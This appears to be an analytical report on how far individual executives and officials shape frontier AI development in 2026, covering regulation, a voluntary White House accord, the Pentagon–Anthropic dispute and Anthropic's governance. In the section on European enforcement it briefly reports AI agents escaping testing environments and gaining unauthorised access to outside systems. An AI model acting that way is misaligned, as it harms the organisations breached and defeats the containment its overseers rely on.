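# Do a few people matter unusually much in AI development? Weak regulation, concentrated authority, speed and the forces that limit individual choice

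## What it means for an outcome to depend on particular people

Historians and social scientists have long disagreed about how far individual leaders change the course of events. At the extremes, some hold that large forces such as economic pressure, technology and rivalry between states determine what happens and leaders merely carry it out, while others hold that events depend on the judgement, temperament and mistakes of a few people. Much of the research falls between these views and examines the conditions under which individuals matter more. Frontier AI, meaning AI models at or near the highest current capability, is a recent case for that research. A few companies train these models, and their leaders make decisions that have effects far outside the companies.

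A concrete version of the question is this: had someone else run a leading AI company in 2026, what would have differed?

For example, on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. No incident forced the decision. Amodei mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment, the fit between what a model does and what its makers intend.

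Another chief executive might well have trained on schedule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the announcement as the sequel to a September essay in which Amodei had called for a slowdown, so the delay fits a view he had already expressed publicly. This is weak evidence that the choice depended on him in particular, since his colleagues may have wanted the same thing. But Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So a different executive might have chosen differently, and the world might still look much the same a year later.

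The other companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook; SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI; and Nvidia, which designs chips that much of the industry uses to train its models. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the executives who met President Donald Trump in late September 2026. Trump and six AI companies then signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The relevant offices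 are therefore chief executive, company director and president of the United States, along with those of the officials who act for the president.

### Two ways for a leader not to matter

The doubts about Amodei's delay correspond to a distinction that the political scientist Fred Greenstein drew in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967). *Action dispensability* is the degree to which the outcome would have been the same without a given act. *Actor dispensability* is the degree to which anyone else in the same position would have done the same thing. People often confuse the two when they argue about whether a leader "mattered", and so misunderstand each other.

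An act can matter enormously even when it doesn't matter who performs it. Suppose an intruder is copying a frontier model's weights off a company's servers, and the chief executive stops the theft by ordering staff to disconnect the servers. Without the order, a criminal group would have the model, but any competent chief executive would have given the same order. An act can also depend entirely on who is in charge and still change almost nothing. For example, an executive with unusual scruples might refuse to sell a voice-cloning product that any likely successor would have sold, only for three rivals to release equivalents within the month.

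In this report, an outcome is *agent-sensitive* if it would probably have been different had another plausible person held the same position. This requires both that the person's act affected the outcome and that the other person would probably have acted differently.

*Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) opens with a case that clearly meets both requirements. In January 1762, Prussia was close to defeat by France, Austria and Russia when the Russian empress Elizabeth, who hated Prussia, died. Her successor, Peter, idolised the Prussian king. He made peace at once and called the Russian armies home, and Prussia survived. Elizabeth would almost certainly have fought on, so it mattered who ruled Russia. The coalition could not defeat Prussia without Russia, so the decision to withdraw mattered too. Peter's wife, Catherine, soon overthrew him, but the coalition never regained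 its advantage.

Cases that clean are rare, and most judgements of this kind rest on imagining a substitute, which nobody can check by rerunning events. Greenstein noted that, strictly speaking, "dispensable" describes the actor's personal characteristics rather than the actor. He recommended "substitutability" as a rough test, which involves imagining how other available people would have performed in comparable circumstances. Dyson, a political scientist who has written on Greenstein's work, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who would have handled the Cuban Missile Crisis if he had won a few more votes in 1960.

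The word "available" matters in Greenstein's test because Amodei should be compared with whoever would really have had the job, rather than with a random person or the executive most hostile to safety work. A company's directors tend to choose from a short list of people with similar training and loyalties, which makes the substitute resemble the original. The comparison is harder for a founder, because without that founder the company might have had another culture or might not exist. The answer therefore depends on whether the imagined replacement happens in October 2026 or at the company's founding.

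### When choices count for more

Greenstein's distinction applies to one act at a time, so it does not explain why some periods seem to contain many acts that matter. Political scientists who study institutions call such periods *critical junctures*. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines one as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short relative to the process it sets off, so a decade might qualify for an outcome a century later but not for one the following year. The probability must also be higher than in the years before and after, which implies that choices made during the juncture limit people's later choices.

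Capoccia and Kelemen count an episode as a critical juncture even if leaders seriously consider a new course and then return to the old one, because a researcher who collects only cases where change occurred will get a biased sample. A year in which governments came close to a binding AI treaty and then backed away could therefore be a critical juncture, even though nothing visible happened.

They also distinguish a juncture from a tipping point. Before a tipping point, a cause builds up steadily and the result becomes more likely each year until it happens, but nobody ever has special influence over it. If cheaper computing and accumulated research drive AI forward this way, a very capable model could arrive suddenly and dramatically without anyone having decided that it should.

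Scholars also disagree about what determines the outcome while several are still possible. The economist Brian Arthur, whom Capoccia and Kelemen discuss, imagined an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers pick the left or the right more or less by chance until one side gets far enough ahead that everyone joins it, so no one chose the result. Capoccia and Kelemen respond with the actual history of European roads. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice across much of the continent. They argue that powerful people decide which path a society takes more often than an accumulation of small accidents does. Capoccia (2016) kept this emphasis in *Critical junctures*, where the decisions of important actors under uncertainty select one path over the others.

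*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* points out that research on critical junctures lacks a theory of causality, so it is hard to know exactly what scholars are claiming when they call an event a juncture. The remedy is to name the outcome each time, along with the alternative it is supposed to have displaced.

Byman and Pollack approach the same problem by looking at leaders, and propose three circumstances in which individuals have more influence on foreign policy. The first is when power is concentrated in one person and the surrounding institutions are weak. They quote Friedrich von Gentz on the Russian emperor in 1818: "What he dreams of at night he can carry out in the morning." The second is when pressures on the leader conflict or are unclear. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British Foreign Office advised Margaret Thatcher against sending a task force, defence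 officials doubted that it could win, the Treasury worried about the cost, and the US government wanted a diplomatic settlement. Thatcher sent the task force anyway, and Byman and Pollack think that without her Britain might well have negotiated. The third is fluidity. When events move fast, one person can act while parliaments and bureaucracies are still deliberating.

Byman and Pollack present these as hypotheses. They drew them mostly from figures like Napoleon, Bismarck, Hitler and Saddam Hussein, and they concede that they concentrated on exceptional people. A list of cases in which leaders mattered a great deal cannot show how often they do. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known proponent of the opposing view, made a serious argument that the conduct of states follows from their relative position in a world with no government above them. A state that neglects its security suffers for it, whoever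 is in charge. The same reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. If every company must keep up with the others or fall away, it hardly matters who runs any one of them.

Management scholars disagreed in the same way about firms. Some thought a company's size, sunk investments and surroundings determine most of what it does, while others thought executives shape the company through the strategy they choose. In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed the concept of *managerial discretion*, the range of options open to a chief executive, which they called a bridge between the two views. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) sets out its three sources.

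- **The industry.** Discretion grows where products differ widely between competitors, the market is expanding and demand is volatile. It shrinks where a few firms dominate, where regulation is heavy, and where competitors, suppliers or customers are powerful.
- **The company.** Age, size, an ingrained culture and large capital commitments all narrow the options, as do insiders with an interest in keeping things as they are. Spare cash and spare talent widen them.
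- **The person.** Executives differ in their tolerance for ambiguity, in how much complexity they can handle, in their power base, and in whether they believe that events are under their own control. One early study found that chief executives with that belief innovated more and took greater risks.

AI companies score high on some of these and low on others. The market is growing fast, but training takes enormous capital, and a handful of suppliers and rivals have a great deal of power. Concentration can also increase or reduce a person's influence, depending on what is concentrated. Byman and Pollack argue that people matter more when authority is concentrated in their hands, while Hambrick and Finkelstein argue that executives have less freedom to act when a few companies dominate their industry. Frontier AI may well have both kinds of concentration. Existing research can't settle the matter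 by measurement. Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tested the original model and that most measured executives' freedom by industry, a method that gives Amodei and Zuckerberg the same score.

### The conditions and what stands against them

Four conditions recur across this work, in different vocabularies: few binding rules, authority in few hands, a novel situation and little time.

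The first two conditions matter for fairly direct reasons. Regulation and strong institutions take options away, and where one person can decide alone, that person's preferences directly shape the decision. Novelty matters because it creates ambiguity. In a note, Greenstein applied to leaders a point Robert Lane and David Sears had made about public opinion: personal differences have more effect where the issue is vague or remote and where people find it hard to assess what an action will lead to. Deciding whether a model nobody has trained yet will be safe fits that description. The effect of time is less clear-cut. Capoccia and Kelemen expect the ordinary constraints to return as a juncture goes on, so brevity favours the individual, but a sufficiently acute emergency can leave only one sensible option.

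The conditions are linked. A technology often has few rules because it is new, and executives often decide alone because there has been no time to set up the committees that would stop them. Counting novelty, weak law and haste as separate evidence may therefore mean counting one fact three times.

Rivals, investors, employees and governments constrain them in different ways. Investors and employees mostly influence the decision itself. If shareholders would remove any chief executive who paused training, nobody who kept the job would pause, and Amodei's personal views would explain little. Rivals can also influence the decision, by putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Or they can leave the decision alone and cancel its effect by building what the cautious company declined to build. Governments can do either, by forbidding a choice or by imposing the same rule on everyone, which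 makes a private choice irrelevant.

### A rough way of keeping count

It helps to have all this in one line. The formula below is plain bookkeeping and comes from no published study:

sensitivity = |p(person) − p(replacement)| × surviving share × size of effect

p(person) is the probability that the actual office-holder makes a certain choice, and p(replacement) is the probability that the most likely substitute would make it. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. The size of effect is what the choice would achieve if nobody responded, and the *surviving share* is the fraction of that effect that remains after rivals and others have responded. The gap between the probabilities captures Greenstein's actor dispensability, and the other two terms capture action dispensability. Because the terms are multiplied, the product is zero if any of them is zero.

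To use invented numbers, suppose one chief executive has a 0.8 chance of choosing caution and the replacement has a 0.3 chance, a gap of 0.5. Suppose also that rivals make up nearly all of the lost ground, so the surviving share is 0.1. The change of person is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5% of the full effect. If the full effect were a six-week delay in the arrival of some capability, 5% would be about two days. With a more like-minded replacement, who had a 0.7 chance of choosing caution, the change would be worth 1%, or roughly ten hours.

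Even a small surviving share can matter, since 5% of a very large effect can exceed all of a modest one. If rivals take a pause as permission to pause as well, the total effect is larger than the direct one and the share rises above 1. If they speed up to exploit the gap, the share could turn negative. Much of the dispute about whether one company's restraint does any good is about the value of this share.

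The share also depends on when it is measured. In *Do leaders matter?*, Edele (2022) reviewed the historian Ian Kershaw's study of twelve European leaders and picked out two extremes. Josip Broz Tito, a commanding personality, held Yugoslavia together and kept it out of the Soviet bloc, but both the country and its communism are now gone. His surviving share was enormous in 1975 and is close to nothing today. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, was by Kershaw's account unexceptional until the collapse of the Soviet empire gave him an opportunity in 1989. He used it to reunify Germany, which is still united.

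Nobody can observe these quantities, so the result of multiplying them is also a guess. The formula is more useful for finding out where two people disagree. Both may think Amodei's personal influence was small, but for opposite reasons. One may think that he was unusual among executives but that his delay achieved nothing. The other may think that the delay did a lot of good but that any sensible person would have ordered it.

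### Four outcomes that may come apart

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a period can be a critical juncture for one institution but not for another. A crisis may transform a country's party system without changing its form of government. The question of whether AI development would have gone differently likewise covers at least four outcomes: whether highly capable AI is built, when, with what safeguards, and under whose control.

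Any one executive seems to have the least influence over *whether* it is built. Amodei himself estimates that if a single company gave up, others in the United States would reach the same point within months, and Chinese companies within a year or so. Stopping would require many people in several countries to refuse to build it at the same time. A head of government arguably has more influence here than a chief executive, because a state can bind many companies at once.

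The distance between competitors roughly limits how much one company's decisions can change when a capability arrives. If a company with a three-month lead stops work altogether, it delays the capability by about three months, provided that no one follows its example and no one was relying on its research. If the company is not in the lead, stopping may cause no delay.

*Safeguards* are different because a rival cannot remove them from another company's model. The September accord also leaves internal controls to the companies, which gives their executives a good deal to decide. How much safeguards help depends on the danger. Careful training protects a company's own users whatever its competitors do, but it does little to prevent a misuse that is just as easy with the model that has the weakest safeguards on the market.

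*Control* covers which company, government and individuals end up directing the most capable systems. A rival catching up does not cancel the effect of an executive's choice on control, because control depends on who the rival is. If the leading company waits six weeks and a competitor passes it, the capability may arrive at nearly the same time, but different people will decide what to do with it.

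## Weak law and what it leaves to executives and officials

Of the four conditions, the scarcity of binding rules is the easiest to check, because statutes are public. The best way to check it is to take particular decisions made by executives at a frontier company and see whether anyone outside the company has the legal power to forbid them. These decisions include when to start a training run, whether staff may use a new model inside the company, whether and when to release it, and whether to loosen its safeguards.

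As of December 2026, the relevant law comes from the US federal government, California and the European Union, with New York due to follow on 1 January 2027. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that a small number of private companies make many of the most consequential choices about frontier AI, while states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. States have turned those powers into rules much more for some decisions than for others.

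### Five decisions and who can stop them

No American law requires a company to ask permission before it trains a model, however large. The nearest federal measure is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced cyber capabilities. It also states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licences or permits for developing or releasing a model.

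California goes a little further. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Each company writes its own framework, and no state official has to approve the framework or the training run.

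In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. But notification is not a request for permission, and the powers the Commission lists do not include halting a training run as such.

The second decision, using a model internally, gets even less outside scrutiny. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The summaries are confidential, and the office cannot order staff to stop using the model. Federal law has no AI-specific rules for internal use, although ordinary computer-crime law still applies if a model breaks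 into someone else's system. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers internal use.

Developers may voluntarily give the US federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. California requires a transparency report by the time a model is deployed, but a worrying report does not block the release. Only the EU has real power to stop a release. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That can keep the model off the European market but has no direct effect on sales in the United States or Asia.

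Of the five choices, delay is the least restricted. None of these laws requires a company to release anything by a set date, so the obstacles to waiting are commercial and contractual.

California's law has the most force over *weakening safeguards*, because a developer must comply with its own published framework. But the developer can also rewrite the framework, and the maximum civil penalty for a violation is $1 million. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September 2026, as Basu noted, so the maximum penalty would have been about a thirty-thousandth of that round. The Commission also has stronger powers here. If an evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask for mitigation, and it can make a company's offers of improvement binding.

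New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will not change this much. The law firm Wiley (2026) reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act uses California's thresholds of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and, for the heavier duties, more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new state office will be able to write further reporting rules. These duties only require disclosure, so a company that meets them may still train and release what it likes.

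### Europe's first enforcement cases

The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Two incidents that summer gave it reason to act. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation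 and the monitoring of how people use the models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Both incidents happened during testing, which may be exempt from the Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes two exemptions. The first covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The paper argues that this exemption is narrow, since a company that also uses the model for ordinary work falls outside it. The second, which OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on, covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. According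 to Bloomberg's sources, officials may answer that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

So even a detailed statute leaves a large decision to whoever runs the office. A commissioner could accept the exemption and close the files or test it in court, depending on how bold they are. Limited staffing adds to that discretion, because an office that cannot pursue every case has to choose among them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

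### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Congress has produced several proposals but has not passed a statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would create federal duties for frontier developers. In exchange, it would preempt, or override, state laws on model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft came out within weeks of a frontier safety bill passing in Illinois, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as part of an unusually active period. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day.

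A Senate draft would go further than either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that its negotiators, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, want a duty of care requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also want to let the federal government block the release of models judged unsafe, a decision companies could challenge in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. In mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests. By early December none of these proposals had become law.

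Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered inconsistent with federal policy, and warned states with "onerous" laws that they could lose some federal broadband money, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains. But a president cannot repeal a state statute, so California's SB 53 binds the companies until Congress displaces it or a court strikes it down.

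### The White House Accord

In place of a statute, the federal government has a promise. The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 is formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's new term for AI. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman and Huang signed for their companies, and Musk for xAI, his AI business. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

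1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
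4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that repairs happen.

Banks organise risk management in much the same way, but they also have a supervisor who can fine or close them. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

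An executive who ignores the accord risks angering the president, which matters to a company that needs federal contracts and permits. How much it matters depends on who is president and what else he wants from the company at the time. The accord therefore puts some pressure on executives but doesn't reduce how much depends on individuals.

### How thin statutes give power to officials

Where Congress has not legislated, officials still have general powers to buy, classify, prosecute and control exports. When a model alarms them, they use whatever power they have, often one that Congress granted for another purpose.

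Congress has never defined a dangerous model, so Trump's June order gives that job to the director of the National Security Agency, who consults other officials and works from a classified benchmark. The administration then wrote a framework for reviewing models before release, showed it to a few large companies in August and declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A new director could presumably bring different models under review without a change in the law.

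An executive order's terms are also easier to change than a statute's. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, compares the signed order with a draft from May. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the order Trump signed allowed 30. He could make that change without a vote in Congress, and companies with access to him could argue their case in private.

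People who want very different things from regulation have objected to this arrangement. Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer's complaint illustrates that weak law does not always mean weak government. A company may prefer a strict rule that it can read to a voluntary one whose meaning an official can change.

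### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what can happen when executives and officials both have wide discretion. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed the department to require terms that allowed "any lawful use" of the AI it bought. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

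No statute settled either point. The department's rules on autonomous weapons are its own policy, which a secretary can revise. Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology because agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone. If Congress had banned both uses, Anthropic would have had little to ask for. Because it had not, the limits depended on a contract negotiation between two men who distrusted each other.

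Hegseth met Amodei in late February and gave him until 27 February to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, and also to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic's models were dangerous to rely on and the second that the government couldn't do without them. Amodei refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had intended mainly for foreign sabotage and espionage.

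OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google reached its own agreement in the spring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company's contract preserved limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous force, so the companies that took the work may not have agreed to everything Anthropic had refused.

The government had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both, with different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was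 a security risk. Every AI developer has that ability, so the reasoning could presumably extend to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Most defense secretaries would dislike a supplier with a veto over military operations, and another Trump appointee would probably have pushed for similar terms. The punishment seems to have depended more on Hegseth himself. The ordinary response to a supplier who won't accept the terms is to cancel the contract and buy from someone else, and at least two other suppliers were ready. A more conventional secretary might well have done only that. But Trump also gave an order of his own, and a replacement would have worked for the same president, so Hegseth may have mattered less than this comparison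 suggests.

The evidence on Amodei is better because other executives faced the same customer at nearly the same time and signed. His refusal seems to have depended on him, or at least on Anthropic. But it had very little direct effect on the military, since the Pentagon got its AI from Anthropic's rivals. The refusal did keep Anthropic's own models out of uses the company opposed, and it made a dispute over contract terms public. Anthropic was able to bear the consequences. Lotz notes that the company made its stock market debut in November, while the designation upheld in September was still in force.

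Individual judges mattered too. The panel split two to one, so one different judge could have changed the outcome. Judicial review usually reduces the influence of individual officials, but in this case it also gave some of that influence to the judges who happened to be on the panel.

### Two governors and nearly the same law

To judge how much one person mattered, we usually have to imagine what someone else would have done in the same position. State AI law offers something close to a real comparison, because two governors faced strict frontier AI bills within about a year of each other.

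California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down fully before training began, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave qualified support to an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and the legislature did not override the veto. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

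Newsom then convened a group of experts to develop a policy framework, and on 29 September 2025 he signed the milder SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists TechNet, a technology industry association, among the groups that opposed the bill unless it was amended. According to another analysis, from the California Legislature, amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries.

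New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's bill in December 2025 and then had it rewritten, as she had already agreed with legislators. The version she signed prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled largely on California's.

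Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in California and Hochul signed a bill in New York, yet both states ended up with transparency laws. That suggests Newsom's personal judgement affected the content less than the pressures on both governors, which included industry opposition and, by the time Hochul negotiated, federal hostility to state AI laws. But Hochul was copying California's existing law, so the resemblance may instead reflect Newsom's influence. If he had signed SB 1047, she might have had a stricter model to copy.

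His veto probably made more difference to timing. If the governor had signed SB 1047, it would have put duties on developers before SB 53 existed and well before the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests. It is unclear whether those duties would have prevented the breaches. A lawsuit or quick amendments might have weakened SB 1047, just as negotiation weakened the RAISE Act.

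### Whether binding rules would leave executives more room

This evidence supports the first condition fairly well. In the United States, no official has an express statutory power to stop a frontier company from training, internally using or releasing a model because it is unsafe. But this doesn't establish that executives have unusual freedom, because some legal choices would lead any executive to lose the job. If caution makes a company lose ground to competitors, the absence of law leaves that pressure in place, and a binding rule might give a cautious executive more freedom.

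A law that forbids short safety tests can let a chief executive run a longer one that her directors would otherwise refuse. Suppose that each week a company falls behind its rivals costs it $100 million, and that its directors will accept a loss of up to $300 million for the sake of safety. The chief executive wants to test a new model for eight weeks, while rivals test for two. Her plan would put the company six weeks behind and cost $600 million, so the directors allow her only five weeks. If a law made every company test for at least six weeks, her plan would put the company only two weeks behind and cost $200 million, and the directors would agree.

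A law can give executives more room for caution without making it matter more who is in charge. Before the law, a cautious executive could test for five weeks, while a careless one would match the rivals at two. After it, the cautious executive could test for up to nine weeks, and the careless one would test for six. The gap is still three weeks. If the first few weeks of testing find most of the serious problems, three extra weeks would find fewer of them after six weeks of testing than after two, so the law would make the outcome both safer and less agent-sensitive.

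The argument holds only if the rule binds the rivals who matter. The federal review framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and Nolan points out that this would exclude the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. The rule must also set a minimum standard, because a law that required everyone to use one testing method could prevent an executive from using a better one.

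The Pentagon dispute suggests another version of the argument, in which the pressure comes from the state. Anthropic had the legal right to refuse Hegseth's terms, but no statute supported the limits it wanted, and the government could make refusal expensive. A legal ban on the two disputed uses would have protected Anthropic and stopped the department from getting the same service elsewhere.

Amodei himself wants binding rules. His November essay proposed federal legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He wants any federal law to act mainly as "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. His position can be read as self-interested, since smaller companies fear that safety frameworks will entrench the largest ones. Chesterman observes that technology companies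 increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. That is a reason to give more weight to how a company lobbies on a particular bill than to what its chief executive writes.

Executives have nonetheless shown restraint without any law to protect them. Anthropic delayed pretraining, and by Lotz's account it has also paused model launches, given outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Competition evidently did not prevent these choices. OpenAI operated under the same federal law, but its executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu cites. When companies behave differently under the same rules, part of the difference must come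 from inside the companies, though not necessarily from the chief executive.

Executives have at least as much freedom as these examples show. Amodei could order a six-week delay and remain in charge. That is only weak evidence that he could do the same with a six-month delay, which he estimates could erase an American company's entire lead over its domestic rivals. A rule binding those rivals would help a cautious executive most with decisions of that size.

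## Who holds authority inside the frontier companies

When Amodei delayed Anthropic's next training run, nobody in the company with the power to overrule him did so. How much he mattered to the decision depends partly on who those people were and what they could have done.

Authority in a large company usually has four layers. Shareholders elect the board of directors and vote on rare, large questions such as a merger. The directors supervise management and appoint or dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and senior staff run the company. Internal safety bodies test models and advise on whether to go ahead. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) finds that executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy the models. Shareholders don't vote on a training run, and directors mostly learn about one from the executives they supervise.

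The upper layers still matter because they determine who the chief executive is and how secure the job is. An executive whom nobody can dismiss can make choices that would get another executive dismissed. Many technology founders have protected themselves with *multi-class shares*, some of which carry far more votes than others. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. AI founders are not alone in using this structure, though Anthropic's version is unusually elaborate.

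### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic sold about $79 billion of new shares in its November stock market debut, at an announced price of $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), but the buyers got very little say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before such a sale, describes five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A, which has one vote per share. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N, which has no votes except where the law requires them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which has votes on a few limited matters. Most of the power lies in two single shares, one Class F and one Class T, which give their holders no claim on the company's profits.

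The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. It belongs to the Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to cast its votes, so Dario Amodei needs the support of three others. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the 50.1%. Anthropic told Class A investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

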